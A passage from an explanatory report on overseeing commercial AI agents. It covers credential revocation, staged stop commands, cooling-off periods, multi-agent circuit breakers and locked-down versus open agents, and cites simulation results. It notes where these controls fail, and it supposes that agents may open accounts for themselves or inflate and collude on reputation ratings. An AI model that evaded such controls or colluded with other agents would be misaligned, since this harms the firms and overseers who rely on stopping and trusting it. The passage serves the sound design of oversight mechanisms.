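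A delay is less restrictive than requiring approval because the action goes ahead if nobody objects. The Australian report proposes cooling-off periods before deals between agents become final. Suppliers would have to agree to the delay, and some would charge for reserving stock or holding a price.

### One command to stop everything

Nasdaq can block a trading program with one message because all the program's orders arrive at one place. A firm could do something similar by issuing all of an agent's credentials through a single service that can revoke them with one command. Because an agent may also have passed work to others, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that overseers track every process the agent has started or delegated. The Australian report recommends that shutting down an agent should also shut down the agents it launched, and that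 each agent should expire after a set time in case the shutdown signal never reaches it.

Revoking credentials stops every mechanism that requires the agent to act again. It doesn't correct a false record that other software is already reading or cancel an order that a supplier has accepted. It may also miss a signed-in website session or an account that the agent opened for itself. Both documents propose these stop mechanisms without testing them, and neither shows how quickly one command could work across payments, contracts and code.

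Stopping an agent midway can itself do harm. Suppose the packaging agent orders the right number of boxes, pays the $4,000, and is about to sign the delivery terms when someone revokes its credentials. The supplier has the money but no delivery date. It emails the terms to the agent's inbox, which nobody now reads, and the firm runs out of packaging. Similarly, if the agent were stopped after cancelling a maintenance contract but before signing its replacement, the machines would have no cover.

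Trading programs can have the same problem. If a program is halted after it sells one option but before it buys a second for protection, the possible loss is much larger than if both trades had gone through. The broker knows exactly which step is missing, but a general agent may have unfinished transactions with several firms, and the only full record of them may be in the agent's own notes.

A firm can reduce this harm by ordering the steps so that the agent can be paused safely after each one. The agent should sign the delivery terms before it pays, and the new maintenance contract before it cancels the old one. The stop command could also have two levels, the milder of which would block new commitments and give an employee a list of unfinished ones to complete or cancel. The stronger level would revoke everything at once, for cases such as an agent that is deleting data. Tomašev and colleagues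 also call for a safe way to resume work after a mistaken stop, which again requires a reliable record of what the agent had finished.

### Circuit breakers for many agents

A stop command applies to one firm's agents, whereas a stock exchange's circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone after a sharp fall in prices. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version for markets in which agents trade with each other. Software would monitor for warning signs such as a sudden jump in transactions, one group taking most of a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. It would first raise costs or slow particular agents or parts of the market. In the worst case, it would pause everything except essential activity until someone found the cause.

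This control could slow a shared fault or a fast chain of errors between firms. It would not help with one agent's wrong order, which looks like any other transaction at the market level.

A circuit breaker has to act before the damage is done, and the evidence on whether it can is mixed. In Mohammadi's simulation, a breaker halted all fifty agents once their losses reached a limit. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. When the breaker received loss data 50 time steps late, as long as the whole burst of buying lasted, losses ended at 2.2 times the limit, little better than the 2.4 times with no breaker. Wang and Saxena's automatic freeze worked better, though it also halted calm markets. A false alarm in commerce might delay wages or medicine, and it is hard to decide in advance which transactions are essential.

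### A locked-down agent or an open one

The Australian report describes two ways to use agents on the open internet:

| | Locked-down scope | Open participation |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A short, fixed set | A wide range, including tools the agent finds itself |
| Other agents | Treated as possible attackers | Trusted to the extent that shared standards can vouch for them |
| Who supplies the controls | Mainly the firm itself | Many independent bodies, such as identity registries and reputation services |
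| Examples | Answering product questions, processing claims forms | General assistants such as OpenClaw |
| Main drawback | The agent can do much less | Most of the shared infrastructure is immature |

In a locked-down setting, a firm can use nearly all of these controls without anyone's help. In an open one, it can still limit its own agent's credentials and budget and decide whom the agent may deal with, but it can't impose a cooling-off period on strangers or operate a circuit breaker for them. Reputation scores may not make up for these missing controls because, according to the report, agents are expected to supply many of the ratings, and they could inflate them or collude.

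A firm could buy packaging with a restricted agent instead of an open-ended one. The agent could read approved suppliers' catalogues and place orders up to a set maximum, but it could not rent storage, cancel contracts or edit code, so the firm could list its possible effects in advance. However, it also could not find a new supplier when the usual one had run out.

It could recover some of that by dividing the work. A general agent with no power to commit the firm would search for suppliers and fill in a fixed form with the product, unit, quantity and price. A narrow program would check the form against the manager's request and place the order if they matched. The Australian report recommends structured forms because the receiving program can stop when a field is blank or inconsistent. If the manager requested boxes at $4 and the form listed cases at $40, the program would reject the order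 before anyone paid. The check would not catch a manager who typed 10,000 boxes by mistake, or a general agent that copied the manager's request into the form instead of entering what the supplier was selling.
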